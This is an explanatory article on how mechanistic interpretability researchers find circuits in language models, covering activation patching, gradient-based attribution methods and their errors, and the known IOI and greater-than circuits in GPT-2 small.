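# The limits of attribution-based circuit discovery in language models

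## What a circuit is and how patching finds one

A circuit is a subset of a language model's components and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name or naming the country a city is in. Circuit discovery is the search for these subsets. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which studies a neural network's internals to work out how it computes its outputs. Researchers look for circuits because a whole model is too large to inspect piece by piece, but a circuit for one behaviour might be small enough.

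Most search methods use the same kind of experiment. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies an internal value from one run into the other, and measures how much the answer changes. Researchers refined this experiment mainly on tasks that follow a short rule. When the task is to recall a fact, such as which country has Tirana as its capital, the results vary with the set-up and often conflict. This happens partly because of how models store facts and partly because of what the experiment assumes. The assumptions are easy to miss because each looks like a technical detail.

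### The model as a graph

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then adds further vectors to the one at each token's position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. The model's components read from the stream and add their results back to it; the stream itself does no processing. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to that token coming next.

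The components are attention heads and MLP blocks (small feed-forward networks). An attention head moves information between positions. It computes how much weight to give each earlier token, then carries a transformed version of the information there to the current token. An MLP block works on each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model used in much circuit research, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads followed by one MLP block (*How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, 2024). In total, it has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks.

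These components are the usual nodes of the graph, and an edge runs from one component to any later one that can read its output. Because each addition stays in the stream, a head in the tenth layer can directly read the output of a head in the first, so edges join distant layers as well as neighbouring ones. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small.

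The number of edges depends on how a head's inputs are counted. Each head has a query and a key, which together determine which positions it attends to, and a value, which determines what information it moves from them. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) follows the usual practice of giving each of these three inputs its own edge from every earlier component. Twelve layers give 66 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, and each pair of layers has 144 pairs of heads. With three edges per pair of heads, there are 28,512 edges between heads, the figure in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026). The other 3,979 edges start or end at an MLP block, the token embeddings or the final logits.

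A circuit is a subgraph that connects the input to the logits. How much of the model's performance it must recover depends on the definition. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of that performance under a specified intervention and evaluation procedure. Under this definition, changing the procedure can change the circuit even when the model stays the same.

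### Three prompts, and two kinds of task

Every search needs a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which has the same form but produces a different answer. The examples here are three tasks, with the corruptions and scores that Hanna and colleagues use. The name task is indirect object identification (IOI), from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022).

| Task | Clean prompt | Correct answer | Corrupted prompt | Score |
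|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | The second "John" becomes "Sally" | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17 | Any of 42 to 99 | 1741 becomes 1701 | Probability of 42–99 minus probability of 00–41 |
| Capital–country | Tirana, the capital of | Albania | Brasilia, the capital of | Logit of "Albania" minus logit of "Brazil" |

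IOI and greater-than are algorithmic tasks, meaning that the answer follows from the prompt by a short rule. In IOI, the rule is to find the name that occurs only once, which works for any pair of names. The capital–country task requires factual recall. The country is not in the prompt, and no rule leads from the letters of "Tirana" to "Albania", so the model has to retrieve the country from its weights. The 190 examples in the dataset therefore require many separate stored facts, even if the model looks them all up in the same way.

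The line between these kinds of task is not sharp. The greater-than task depends on the order of the numbers, which the model also learned in training. The Tirana prompt also has a rule-like part, since the model must detect that the question is about a capital and move information about the city to the last position. Researchers also classify the tasks differently. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reserves "algorithmic" for addition and Boolean logic and classifies IOI as retrieval from context, while *Beyond Patching* (2026) treats IOI, numeric comparison and factual recall as three families. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes two multiple-choice tasks with similar formats. One states that a box is brown and then asks for its colour. The other asks school science questions, so a model needs both the scientific knowledge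 and a mechanism for picking a letter.

Still, the distinction can correspond to separate groups of components inside a network. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy a token from the prompt when given one cue, and to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised mapping when given another. Removing components from six of the trained models showed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. But they designed the task to have two routes, and a pretrained model may not separate copying from memory so cleanly.

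### Activation patching

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the experiment in its standard form. Applied to the Tirana prompt and one component, it goes like this:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "Tirana, the capital of", and the researcher stores the output of every component. "Albania" should get a higher logit than "Brazil".
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "Brasilia, the capital of", and the researcher stores the outputs again. Now "Brazil" should come out ahead.
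3. In the patched run, the model processes the Tirana prompt once more, but the researcher overwrites the chosen component's output with its stored value from the Brasilia run. Everything later in the model recomputes from the altered stream.
4. The researcher compares the score of the patched run with the scores of the other two.

Putting corrupted values into a clean run, as here, is called noising, and it tests whether the behaviour needs the component. Denoising puts clean values into a corrupted run and tests whether the component's clean value is enough to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda warn against treating the two as symmetric. If a later component works only when two earlier ones both supply a signal, noising either of the earlier ones breaks the behaviour, but denoising just one of them restores nothing. If either signal is enough, denoising finds both earlier components,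 but noising misses them.

A patch traces only the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda compare a prompt about the country Angela Merkel leads with one about the country Joe Biden leads. Patching between them finds components that process the leader's identity but misses any that encode that the answer should be a country, because both prompts share that feature. The same applies to Tirana and Brasilia. This omission is useful for finding where the model distinguishes cities, but misleading if the result is taken as the whole mechanism of recall.

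Noising is one form of ablation, which means removing a component's contribution. Researchers use three forms: zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, and resampling ablation sets it to its value on another prompt. Noising is resampling ablation with the corrupted prompt. The network may never produce a zero there in ordinary use, so zero ablation can break the model even where the component is unimportant. An average can be just as unnatural. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that if a component's outputs lie on a circle, their mean lies at the centre, where there are no outputs. Resampling always inserts a value the component produces on some input, but it needs a suitable second prompt.

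Patching also requires a metric to score the patched run. The logit difference is the model's logit for the correct answer minus its logit for a chosen wrong answer. Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most among the common metrics, for two reasons. It ignores components that only make a name likely at that point, because raising "Mary" and "John" equally leaves the difference unchanged. And since the stream is a sum, each addition to it shifts the logit difference by a roughly fixed amount, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. However, the logit difference can also improve when a patch damages the model. The wrong answer starts out ahead in a corrupted run, so any patch that flattens the model's output will narrow the gap and look like partial recovery.

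### Testing a whole circuit

Patching components one at a time suggests what belongs in a circuit. A separate test then asks whether the chosen parts do the job together. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompts, leaves the circuit's edges alone, and replaces what flows along every other edge with its value from the corrupted run. Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that remains:

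faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here m is the circuit's score, b is the full model's score on the clean prompts, and b′ is the full model's score on the corrupted prompts. A value of 1 means the circuit scores as well as the full model does on clean prompts, and a value of 0 means it scores no better than the full model does on corrupted ones. Values above 1 are possible because some heads consistently push the model away from the right answer, so a circuit that leaves them out can outscore the full model.

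The same faithfulness score can mean different things on different tasks, because b′ depends on the corruption. On IOI, changing the second "John" to "Sally" leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely, so b′ is near zero. Changing Tirana to Brasilia reverses the answer, so b′ is negative. Suppose the model scores 4 on Tirana and −4 on Brasilia. A circuit that has no information about either city, and scores 0, has a faithfulness of (0 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.5. On IOI, with b = 4 and b′ = 0, an equally uninformative circuit has a faithfulness of 0.

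Mueller and colleagues use the score of the model with every component ablated as their baseline, while Hanna and colleagues use the model's score on corrupted prompts. The two baselines are the same when ablation resamples activations from the corrupted prompt, because corrupting all of a model's edges is equivalent to running it on that prompt. They can differ with zero or mean ablation.

Single patches and a test of the whole circuit can give different results, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose three heads matter on the IOI prompt. Heads A and B, in an early layer, each detect that "John" occurs twice. Head C, in a later layer, reads from both and adds 3 to the logit difference if at least one of them detects the repetition. B also adds 1 directly. The score is therefore 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, where no name repeats.

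| Head patched | Score after noising (fall from 4) | Score after denoising (rise from 0) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 (0) | 3 (3) |
| B | 3 (1) | 4 (4) |
| C | 1 (3) | 3 (3) |

Noising gives A no importance because B still supplies the signal, while denoising ranks A level with C. A researcher who noises each head and keeps those with an effect above 2 will keep only C, which scored well only because A and B were intact when it was noised. With A and B corrupted, no signal reaches C, so it adds nothing and the circuit's faithfulness is 0.

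Lowering the threshold to 0.5 adds B to the circuit. The circuit of B and C scores 4, a faithfulness of 1. But A and C together score 3, a faithfulness of 0.75, even though A had no effect in the noising column. Patching single edges shows that B's whole noising effect comes from its direct route to the output. Corrupting only what B sends along that route lowers the score by 1, while corrupting only what B sends to C leaves the score unchanged.

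### The choices in every search

Finding a circuit by patching requires choosing a metric, a contrast prompt, a form of ablation, a unit and a threshold. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that varying the metric and the corruption method changed the results substantially in several settings.

The metric determines which changes in the output count. Logit difference compares the model's logits for two answers. The main alternative, KL divergence, measures how much the model's whole probability distribution changes, so it works for any task but also picks up changes unrelated to the behaviour. It is also unsettled whether a circuit should be scored on how well it performs the task or on how closely it matches the full model, including the parts that hurt the model's performance. Mueller and colleagues measure the two separately.

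Heimersheim and Nanda argue that the contrast prompt largely defines the task. If the corrupted IOI sentence contains a randomly chosen name, patching searches for whatever favours the right name over a random one, which is not the same as whatever produces the right name. Factual recall allows a wider choice of contrasts. Swapping "The Colosseum is in" for "The Louvre is in" locates the part of the model that handles the landmark, while swapping "in the city of" for "in the country of" locates the part that selects which attribute to recall. Both are searches for a factual recall circuit, but they may find different ones.

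Researchers disagree about how much the choice of ablation matters. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small, seemingly reasonable changes in how researchers measure faithfulness, including the ablation they use, often led to significantly different scores. This gives reason to doubt Hanna and colleagues' expectation that mean ablation would give results similar to their own resampling.

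The unit can be coarser or finer than a head. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) lists options including query, key and value activations, single neurons, and separate nodes for each token position. Finer units produce more edges. With a node for every component at every position, *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* counts about 593,000 edges in GPT-2 small on one version of the IOI task, and more than 25 million in Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

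Researchers must also choose a threshold below which an effect is too small to keep. Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC, starts from the full graph and works backwards from the output. It removes one edge at a time, measures how much the KL divergence from the full model grows, and permanently discards the edge if the growth is below the threshold. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. In one of their experiments, the order in which the algorithm tried the edges also affected the result. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1–2% of the edges (roughly 325 to 650 in GPT-2 small) and at least 85% of the performance. Mueller and colleagues avoid choosing a single threshold by measuring faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them.

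ACDC runs the model again for every edge it tests. Bayat Makou and colleagues spent about 736 GPU-hours extracting 75 circuits from models with at most 1.4 billion parameters. Avoiding this much compute is the main reason to estimate a patch's effect from a gradient instead of measuring it.

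## How gradients stand in for patching, and how far they miss

Patching every edge of GPT-2 small takes one forward pass per edge for each prompt pair, or more than 32 million passes for 1,000 pairs. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates the effect of patching each edge from only two forward passes and one backward pass per pair. The backward pass computes gradients, as it does in training. The saving is greater for larger models because the number of passes does not depend on the number of edges. The estimates are less accurate than patching, and the size of the error depends on the component, the task and how researchers measure it.

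### From a patch to a slope

Let a be one component's activation on the clean prompt and a′ its activation on the corrupted prompt. Write M(a) for the model's score as a function of that activation, with the rest of the clean run recomputing around it. Activation patching measures M(a′) − M(a). Attribution patching uses a first-order Taylor expansion, which means following the tangent at the clean point instead of the curve:

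M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇M(a)

The gradient ∇M(a) is the rate at which the score changes with each number in the activation. The two forward passes give a and a′ for every component, and the backward pass gives every gradient.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the idea to edges and called the result edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from component u to component v, u's output z_u is one term in the sum that v reads, so corrupting this edge alone shifts v's input by z′_u − z_u. The estimated effect is

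score(u, v) = (z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L

where L is a loss, usually the task score with its sign reversed, and ∇_v L is its gradient with respect to v's input. If the corruption moves u's output by (2, −1) and the gradient at v's input is (0.3, 0.5), the edge scores 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. One factor depends only on u and the other only on v, so each further edge costs just a dot product. EAP takes the absolute value of each score, averages over prompt pairs and keeps the top k edges. Taking absolute values first stops an edge that helps on some prompts and hurts on others from averaging to nothing.

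The estimate would be exact if the score were a linear function of the activation. Parts of a transformer are linear. Components add their outputs to the stream, and a head with fixed attention weights is a linear function of the values it reads. But the softmax that sets those weights is nonlinear, as are the activation functions in MLP blocks and the normalisation that rescales each component's input from the stream.

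### Where the slope misleads

Suppose the score depends on a single activation a through the sigmoid M(a) = 1/(1 + e^−a), an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. The clean activation is 6 and the corrupted one is 0. Patching lowers the score from 0.998 to 0.500, a change of about −0.50. The slope at 6 is 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a change of −6 × 0.0025, about −0.015. That is 3% of the true effect, and a search with any reasonable threshold would discard the component.

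Denoising turns the underestimate into an overestimate. It starts from 0, where the slope is 0.25, so the tangent predicts a rise of 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, three times the true rise of 0.50. The same component looks negligible when the estimate starts from the other end.

Something close to this happens inside an attention head. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) points out that when only one key changes, the attention weight on its token is exactly a sigmoid of the match between key and query. When a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, that weight is on the flat part of the sigmoid, where the gradient is near zero.

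Syed and colleagues checked EAP's estimates against real patches on the docstring task, in which a small model completes the documentation of a Python function. The match was weak, with an R² of 0.27, and the line of best fit suggested that EAP overstated effects by about a factor of two. For the worst-estimated edges, they traced the score as the activation moved from clean to corrupted. The score followed a concave curve, steep at first and then flatter, so the initial slope overstated the full effect. EAP's rankings still recovered published circuits well, even though its estimates of effect size were poor.

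### EAP-IG, AtP* and RelP

EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues introduced, targets flat spots at the clean input. It borrows integrated gradients (IG), a technique for judging which input words matter to a network, and averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input:

score(u, v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ ∇_v L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)), for k = 1, …, m

Here z and z′ without subscripts are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5. In the sigmoid example the five points are 1.2, 2.4, 3.6, 4.8 and 6, with slopes of 0.178, 0.076, 0.026, 0.008 and 0.002. The slopes average 0.058, which gives an estimate of −0.35. That is much better than −0.015 but still 30% short, because the formula samples each fifth of the path at its clean end, where this curve is flatter. Sampling the midpoints instead would give −0.50.

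The averaging also makes KL divergence usable as the metric. Before any patch, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and EAP would give every edge a score of zero. EAP-IG takes gradients at blended inputs, where the divergence is not at its minimum. *Beyond Patching* recommends EAP-IG with KL divergence for factual prompts with several acceptable answers, where no single wrong answer is a natural contrast.

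Even with more steps, EAP-IG still differs from activation patching. Only one number changes in the sigmoid example, but in a real model, blending the inputs changes every activation at once, so an edge's score includes its interactions with everything else that is changing. A slower variant changes one head's activation at a time while holding the others at their clean values, and with enough steps it converges to the true patching effect.

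Kramár and colleagues designed AtP* to find important components that attribution patching misses. They worry less about false positives, since a researcher can patch the shortlisted components directly and drop those with no effect. But finding a missed component requires patching everything, and a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations.

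The first of AtP*'s two changes deals with saturated attention. To score a query, AtP* combines the corrupted prompt's query with the clean keys, recomputes the attention weights exactly, and uses a gradient only for the effect of those weights on the output. It treats keys similarly, and the whole fix takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

The second change, GradDrop, deals with cancellation. Suppose a component raises the score by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, for a true effect of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 11%, the estimate is about 0.001 and the component is missed. GradDrop blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, recomputes all the scores and averages their absolute values. The component scores 1.0 when the later layer is blocked, which raises its average enough to put it on the shortlist. GradDrop takes one backward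 pass per layer, and it helps less on a large dataset because the cancellation tends to be specific to a prompt.

One of their tests, on Pythia-12B, examined factual recall by swapping Barcelona for Beijing in a short template about which country a city is in. The attention fix removed most of the false negatives among attention components, and GradDrop recovered the neurons that plain attribution patching had missed most badly. Even without these changes, attribution patching beat every other shortcut they tried, both on this pair and on an IOI pair. The method does not appear to break down on recall, though this test covers only one fact in one template.

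Relevance patching (*RelP*; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the activation difference but replaces the gradient, to reduce the noise that gradients pick up as they pass backwards through many nonlinear layers. The replacement comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards and divides it among each layer's inputs by fixed rules. Most of these rules treat part of a nonlinear operation as constant, such as the divisor in a normalisation layer or the attention weights.

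GELU, the activation function in GPT-2's MLP blocks, multiplies its input x by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on x. RelP holds that factor fixed. For a neuron with x = −1, moving the input to zero changes the output by +0.16. The tangent at x = −1 gives an estimate of −0.08, which has the wrong sign, while the fixed factor gives the exact change. The fixed factor is exact only for a move to zero, so RelP remains an approximation for ordinary patches.

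On 100 IOI prompts, RelP's gains over attribution patching were largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with true patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956 with the same amount of compute. Gains on attention outputs were smaller. This may be partly because RelP freezes the attention weights, so its scores omit any effect a component has on where later heads attend. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on IOI and subject–verb agreement, but not on factual recall. Different repairs to attribution patching also produce different scores. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports an average rank correlation of only 0.36 between scores from RelP and EAP-IG.

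### Measuring the error with curvature

Each of these methods starts from a suspected cause of error. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, instead ask how large the error is for a given component. Writing δ for a′ − a, they carry the Taylor expansion one term further:

error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. The first term therefore measures how sharply the score curves in the direction of the patch. The bound on the remainder grows with the cube of the patch's size, so the first term dominates when the patch is small.

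That term can be computed without building H. Differentiating the single number ∇M · δ takes one extra backward pass and gives Hδ, known as a Hessian-vector product (HVP). Adding ½ δᵀHδ to the original estimate gives the corrected one. On GPT-2 small, scoring all edges over 100 examples took 1.6 seconds with EAP, 4.9 with EAP-IG and 5.8 with the HVP correction.

The same quantity gives a warning signal. Zhang and Wang's reliability score is the size of the curvature term relative to the first-order estimate:

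R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |∇M · δ|)

In the sigmoid example, the curvature term is −0.044 and the first-order estimate is −0.015, so R is about 3, ten times the threshold of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang suggest. This correctly indicates that the first-order estimate is unreliable, but adding the curvature term moves it only to −0.06, because at 6 the curve is almost straight as well as almost flat. For cases like this, Zhang and Wang split the patch into K smaller steps and recompute the slope and curvature at the start of each. Five steps give −0.49, close to the true value of −0.50. If the curve is smooth enough, the bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

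R catches most large errors but also flags many components without them. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large. R did much better when Zhang and Wang excluded the components with the smallest patches or effects, which rarely matter to a circuit. On IOI in GPT-2 small, correcting only the heads flagged at a stricter threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit with 28% of the computation.

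Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small (L4H11) belongs to the published IOI circuit and has the seventh-largest effect under true patching, at 0.765. Attribution patching estimates its effect at 0.174 and ranks it 27th, so a search that keeps the top 20 heads would miss it. Its reliability score is 1.32. The HVP correction raises the estimate to 0.404, which is only about half the true value but enough to move the head to 12th place. With the correction, the estimated top 20 includes all of the true top 20 heads, up from 19.

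Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to nonlinearities later in the network rather than the one at the patched component. For attention heads this follows from the set-up, since they patch a head's output just before a linear step. For neurons the evidence is weaker than they suggest. They report that the correction ½f″(z)δ², which uses only the curvature of the neuron's activation function, produces errors above 750%. But that formula leaves out how strongly the neuron's output affects the score, so it would fail even if local curvature caused all the error. Their results on Pythia-410M also suggest that the activation function contributes much of the error, because the median error is 35% for patches made just before it and 4% for patches made just after it.

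### Is the error larger on facts?

Zhang and Wang's comparison across tasks seems to show a clear divide. They measure top-5 relative error, which is the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, divided by the range of true effects. Each cell below gives the error of plain attribution patching, then the error after the five-step correction.

| Model | IOI | Greater-than | Factual |
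|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18.1% → 3.0% | 44.1% → 23.3% | – |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3% → 18.0% | 35.7% → 21.5% | 68.7% → 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% → 2.9% | – | 41.6% → 32.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% → 6.6% | 7.4% → 0.6% (one step) | 51.7% → 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% → 3.5% | 19.5% → 6.5% | 53.2% → 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | – | 60.8% → 56.9% |

The factual error is roughly three times the IOI error in all four models with results on both tasks. The correction removes 60–84% of the IOI error in every model except Pythia-410M, where the patches are so large that a single correction step overshoots and doubles the error. On factual prompts, it removes at most 23%. The very low greater-than figure for Gemma-2-2B deserves little weight because Gemma's tokenizer splits the two-digit numbers the task depends on.

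The tasks also differ in how their prompts are corrupted. The IOI corruption swaps a name, while for the other two tasks Zhang and Wang replace the token at position 3 with a random one from the vocabulary. In "The war lasted from the year 1741", position 3 comes before the year, so the patches trace the effect of a garbled word instead of the number to be compared. In a factual prompt, the random token might corrupt the subject or replace a word that hardly matters. These differences make the tasks harder to compare, but the random token can't fully explain the differences in error, because Llama-3.1-8B has the same error on greater-than, with a random token, as on IOI, with a name swap.

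Two other differences look less serious. There are only 35 to 55 factual prompts, but in the models Zhang and Wang checked, the estimated benefit of the correction stabilized after 10 to 15 prompts. They also score the log-probability of the right answer instead of the logit difference, which adds some curvature at the output. In a test on neurons in Pythia-410M, that choice changed the error only from 39% to 41%.

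The error measure matters far more. Across all attention heads in Pythia-410M, on factual prompts with the same random-token corruption, the median error of attribution patching is 4.1%, and one HVP correction reduces it to 1.1%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correction reduces it from 5.4% to 0.5%. The typical head on a factual prompt is therefore easy to estimate and easy to correct. The difficult heads are the few with the largest effects, which a circuit search most needs to get right.

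The ranking results fit this picture. Zhang and Wang averaged each head's score over prompts and compared the resulting ranking with the one from true patching. The rank correlation was highest, at 0.72, for factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B, against 0.65 for IOI in the same model and 0.35 for IOI in Pythia-410M. Yet attribution patching recovers only 47% of the true top five heads on Gemma's factual prompts, compared with 87% on IOI. The 47% must be an average over individual prompts, because a single comparison of five heads can only give a multiple of 20%. Attribution patching can therefore rank heads well on average over a set of facts and still pick the wrong top heads for a particular fact.

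In an appendix, Zhang and Wang test a fairer corruption that swaps one subject for another, as in "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "The Colosseum is located in". The HVP correction cut the average error by 54% in GPT-2 small and 59% in Pythia-410M, so it can work when the two prompts differ in a fact. But these averages cover all heads, and the average head was already easy to correct, so the result does not show that the random token caused the large factual errors in the table. Zhang and Wang give no top-5 error for these swaps and did not run them on Gemma, Qwen or Llama. The number of prompts is also uncertain, since the text says 49 and the table 46, though the record counts fit 49.

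A follow-up, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), makes the divide look even less general. It compared tasks on the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-9B, using the logit difference as the score. Plain attribution patching was off by 1.8% of the total effect on factual prompts, 1.5% on IOI and 1.4% on subject–verb agreement. Zhang and Wang had reported 61% for factual prompts in the same model. The unit, the score and the error measure all changed between the two papers, so it is unclear which change closed the gap.

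Which task requires more actual patching also depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues counted how many neurons per layer they had to patch, rather than estimate with gradients, to bring the total error below 1%. Gemma-2-9B needed 5,664 on factual prompts and 2,416 on IOI. Qwen3-14B needed none on factual prompts and 8,016 on IOI.

### Why the factual error resists correction

Corrections based on derivatives have limited success in reducing attribution patching's error on factual prompts. Zhang and colleagues found that the method tends to misjudge the same heads in the same way from one factual prompt to the next. They actually patched a sample of heads on 50 prompts, recorded each head's typical error, and added it to the estimates for new prompts. In two Qwen models, this cut the error in heads' average effects by 75–79%. On IOI, the same procedure made no clear difference in one model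 and raised the error by 52% in the other. A version that estimated the errors from curvature cut the error on factual prompts by 46%. The two versions covered different numbers of heads, but the gap suggests that curvature at the clean point accounts for only part of the error on these prompts.

The error on factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B was more than twice the error on IOI in Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang's hard case. Their theory had led them to expect an error between that and the one for their easy case, IOI in GPT-2 small. Using five steps instead of one reduced the error on Gemma's factual prompts only from 43.2% to 40.7%. If the one-step error were an ordinary Taylor remainder, five steps should shrink its bound 25-fold.

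Per-head integrated gradients should converge to the true effect, but their error stops falling at almost the same level as the five-step correction's. With ten steps, the error is 40.6% on Gemma-2-2B, and the two methods differ by at most half a percentage point on Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-410M and Qwen2.5-1.5B.

I can only guess at the cause. The two methods sample the path differently, yet they agree in three models, which suggests to me that both have nearly converged and that the patching measurements they are compared with differ in some way from the quantity they estimate. The difference might come from numerical precision, since Zhang and Wang kept gradients in 32-bit precision but used mixed precision elsewhere. If so, part of the apparent difficulty of factual recall would be an artefact of measurement. Another possibility is that the score changes abruptly over a short stretch of the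 path, perhaps where a later head switches its attention from one token to another, and that a handful of sample points misses the jump. But it would be a coincidence for both methods to miss by the same amount in all three models. Tracing the score along the whole path for the five leading heads, as Syed and colleagues did for their docstring edges, would help to separate these explanations, but Zhang and Wang do not report such a trace.

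## What the methods recover on algorithmic tasks

An error in one head's score matters only if it makes the search return the wrong circuit. Checking for that requires a circuit that is already known. Researchers had traced a few by hand in small models, and the circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) and greater-than in GPT-2 small became standard tests. Search methods find much of both circuits, but each method's performance depends on the metric, the ablation and what counts as success.

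### The IOI circuit

GPT-2 small is reliable at IOI. Over 100,000 sentences, *Interpretability in the Wild* reports a mean logit difference of 3.56, with the right name ahead of the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Three steps are enough to get the answer:

1. Find every name in the sentence so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that appears twice (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

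The researchers looked for the heads that carry out these steps using path patching, which replaces what a head sends along one chosen route and leaves its other effects alone. They started with the heads that write directly to the logits, then looked for the heads that influence those, and so on. The replacement values came from sentences with three different names. They found a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9.

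| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repetition |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy "John" to the position of the next word |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", find that copy and signal a repetition |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the last position and steer the name movers away from "John" |
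| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly take over if the name movers stop working |

Attribution patching ranked head 4.11 only 27th. This head belongs to the longer of two routes for detecting the repetition, because an induction head can find the first "John" only if a previous-token head has marked the word after it.

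The signal that reaches the name movers mostly carries information about position. Patching in altered versions of it gave a logit difference close to 2.31 × p + 0.99 × n. Here p is 1 if the signal points to the correct position and −1 if it points to the other name's position, and n is defined the same way for the name itself. The signal therefore steers the name movers away from a position in the sentence more than from the word "John".

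The 26-head circuit keeps 87% of the logit difference when every other head is mean-ablated. The researchers left the MLP blocks running, so this figure covers only attention heads. The model cannot do the task without the MLP blocks after the first, and the circuit does not explain why. A 13-head version with no negative or backup heads matched the full model's score about as well, so the score alone was not enough to detect that half the circuit was missing. In a harder test, the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. For some sets of heads, the two scores differed by as much as 3.09, so the 26 heads do not account for everything the model can use.

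### The greater-than circuit

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) uses path patching to trace how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". On 10,000 sentences like this, the model gave valid end years 81.7 percentage points more probability than invalid ones. In the corrupted prompt, the start year ends in 01, so a component that normally raises the probability of years after 32 raises that of years after 01 instead. These include 02 to 32, which are too early for the original sentence.

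The circuit consists of seven heads in layers 5 to 9 and the last four MLP blocks, 8 to 11. The heads attend to the start year and bring it to the last position. When their outputs are translated into scores for each token, the start year stands out. MLP blocks 9 and 10 do the comparison, raising the scores of only the years above 32. Block 11 raises the scores of roughly the next 50 years, which limits how long the war can last.

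When only the circuit's connections carried the normal sentence and the rest of the model received the 01 version, the probability difference was 72.7 points, about 89% of the full model's. Swapping the two inputs gave a difference of −36.6 points. Hanna and colleagues' later work on EAP-IG found that circuits for year spans also work on price ranges and number sequences, and vice versa. This suggests a shared mechanism for comparing numbers rather than memorised facts about wars.

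### Automating the search with ACDC

Tracing a circuit by hand takes many rounds of patching. Conmy and colleagues automated this with ACDC, which works backwards from the output and discards each edge whose removal barely changes the model's predictions. Each test gives corrupted values to the edge being tested and to every edge already discarded. For the IOI circuit below, the researchers also removed edges that no longer lay on a path from input to output.

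ACDC tests each edge with its earlier deletions in place, which helps when one component can stand in for another. In the invented example with three heads, head C responds if either A or B detects a repetition. Noising either edge into C has no effect while the other is intact, so a search that scores edges separately drops both, and no signal reaches C. ACDC drops whichever edge it tests first and keeps the other, because removing both would cut C off. The resulting circuit works, but the order of testing determines whether A or B supplies the signal.

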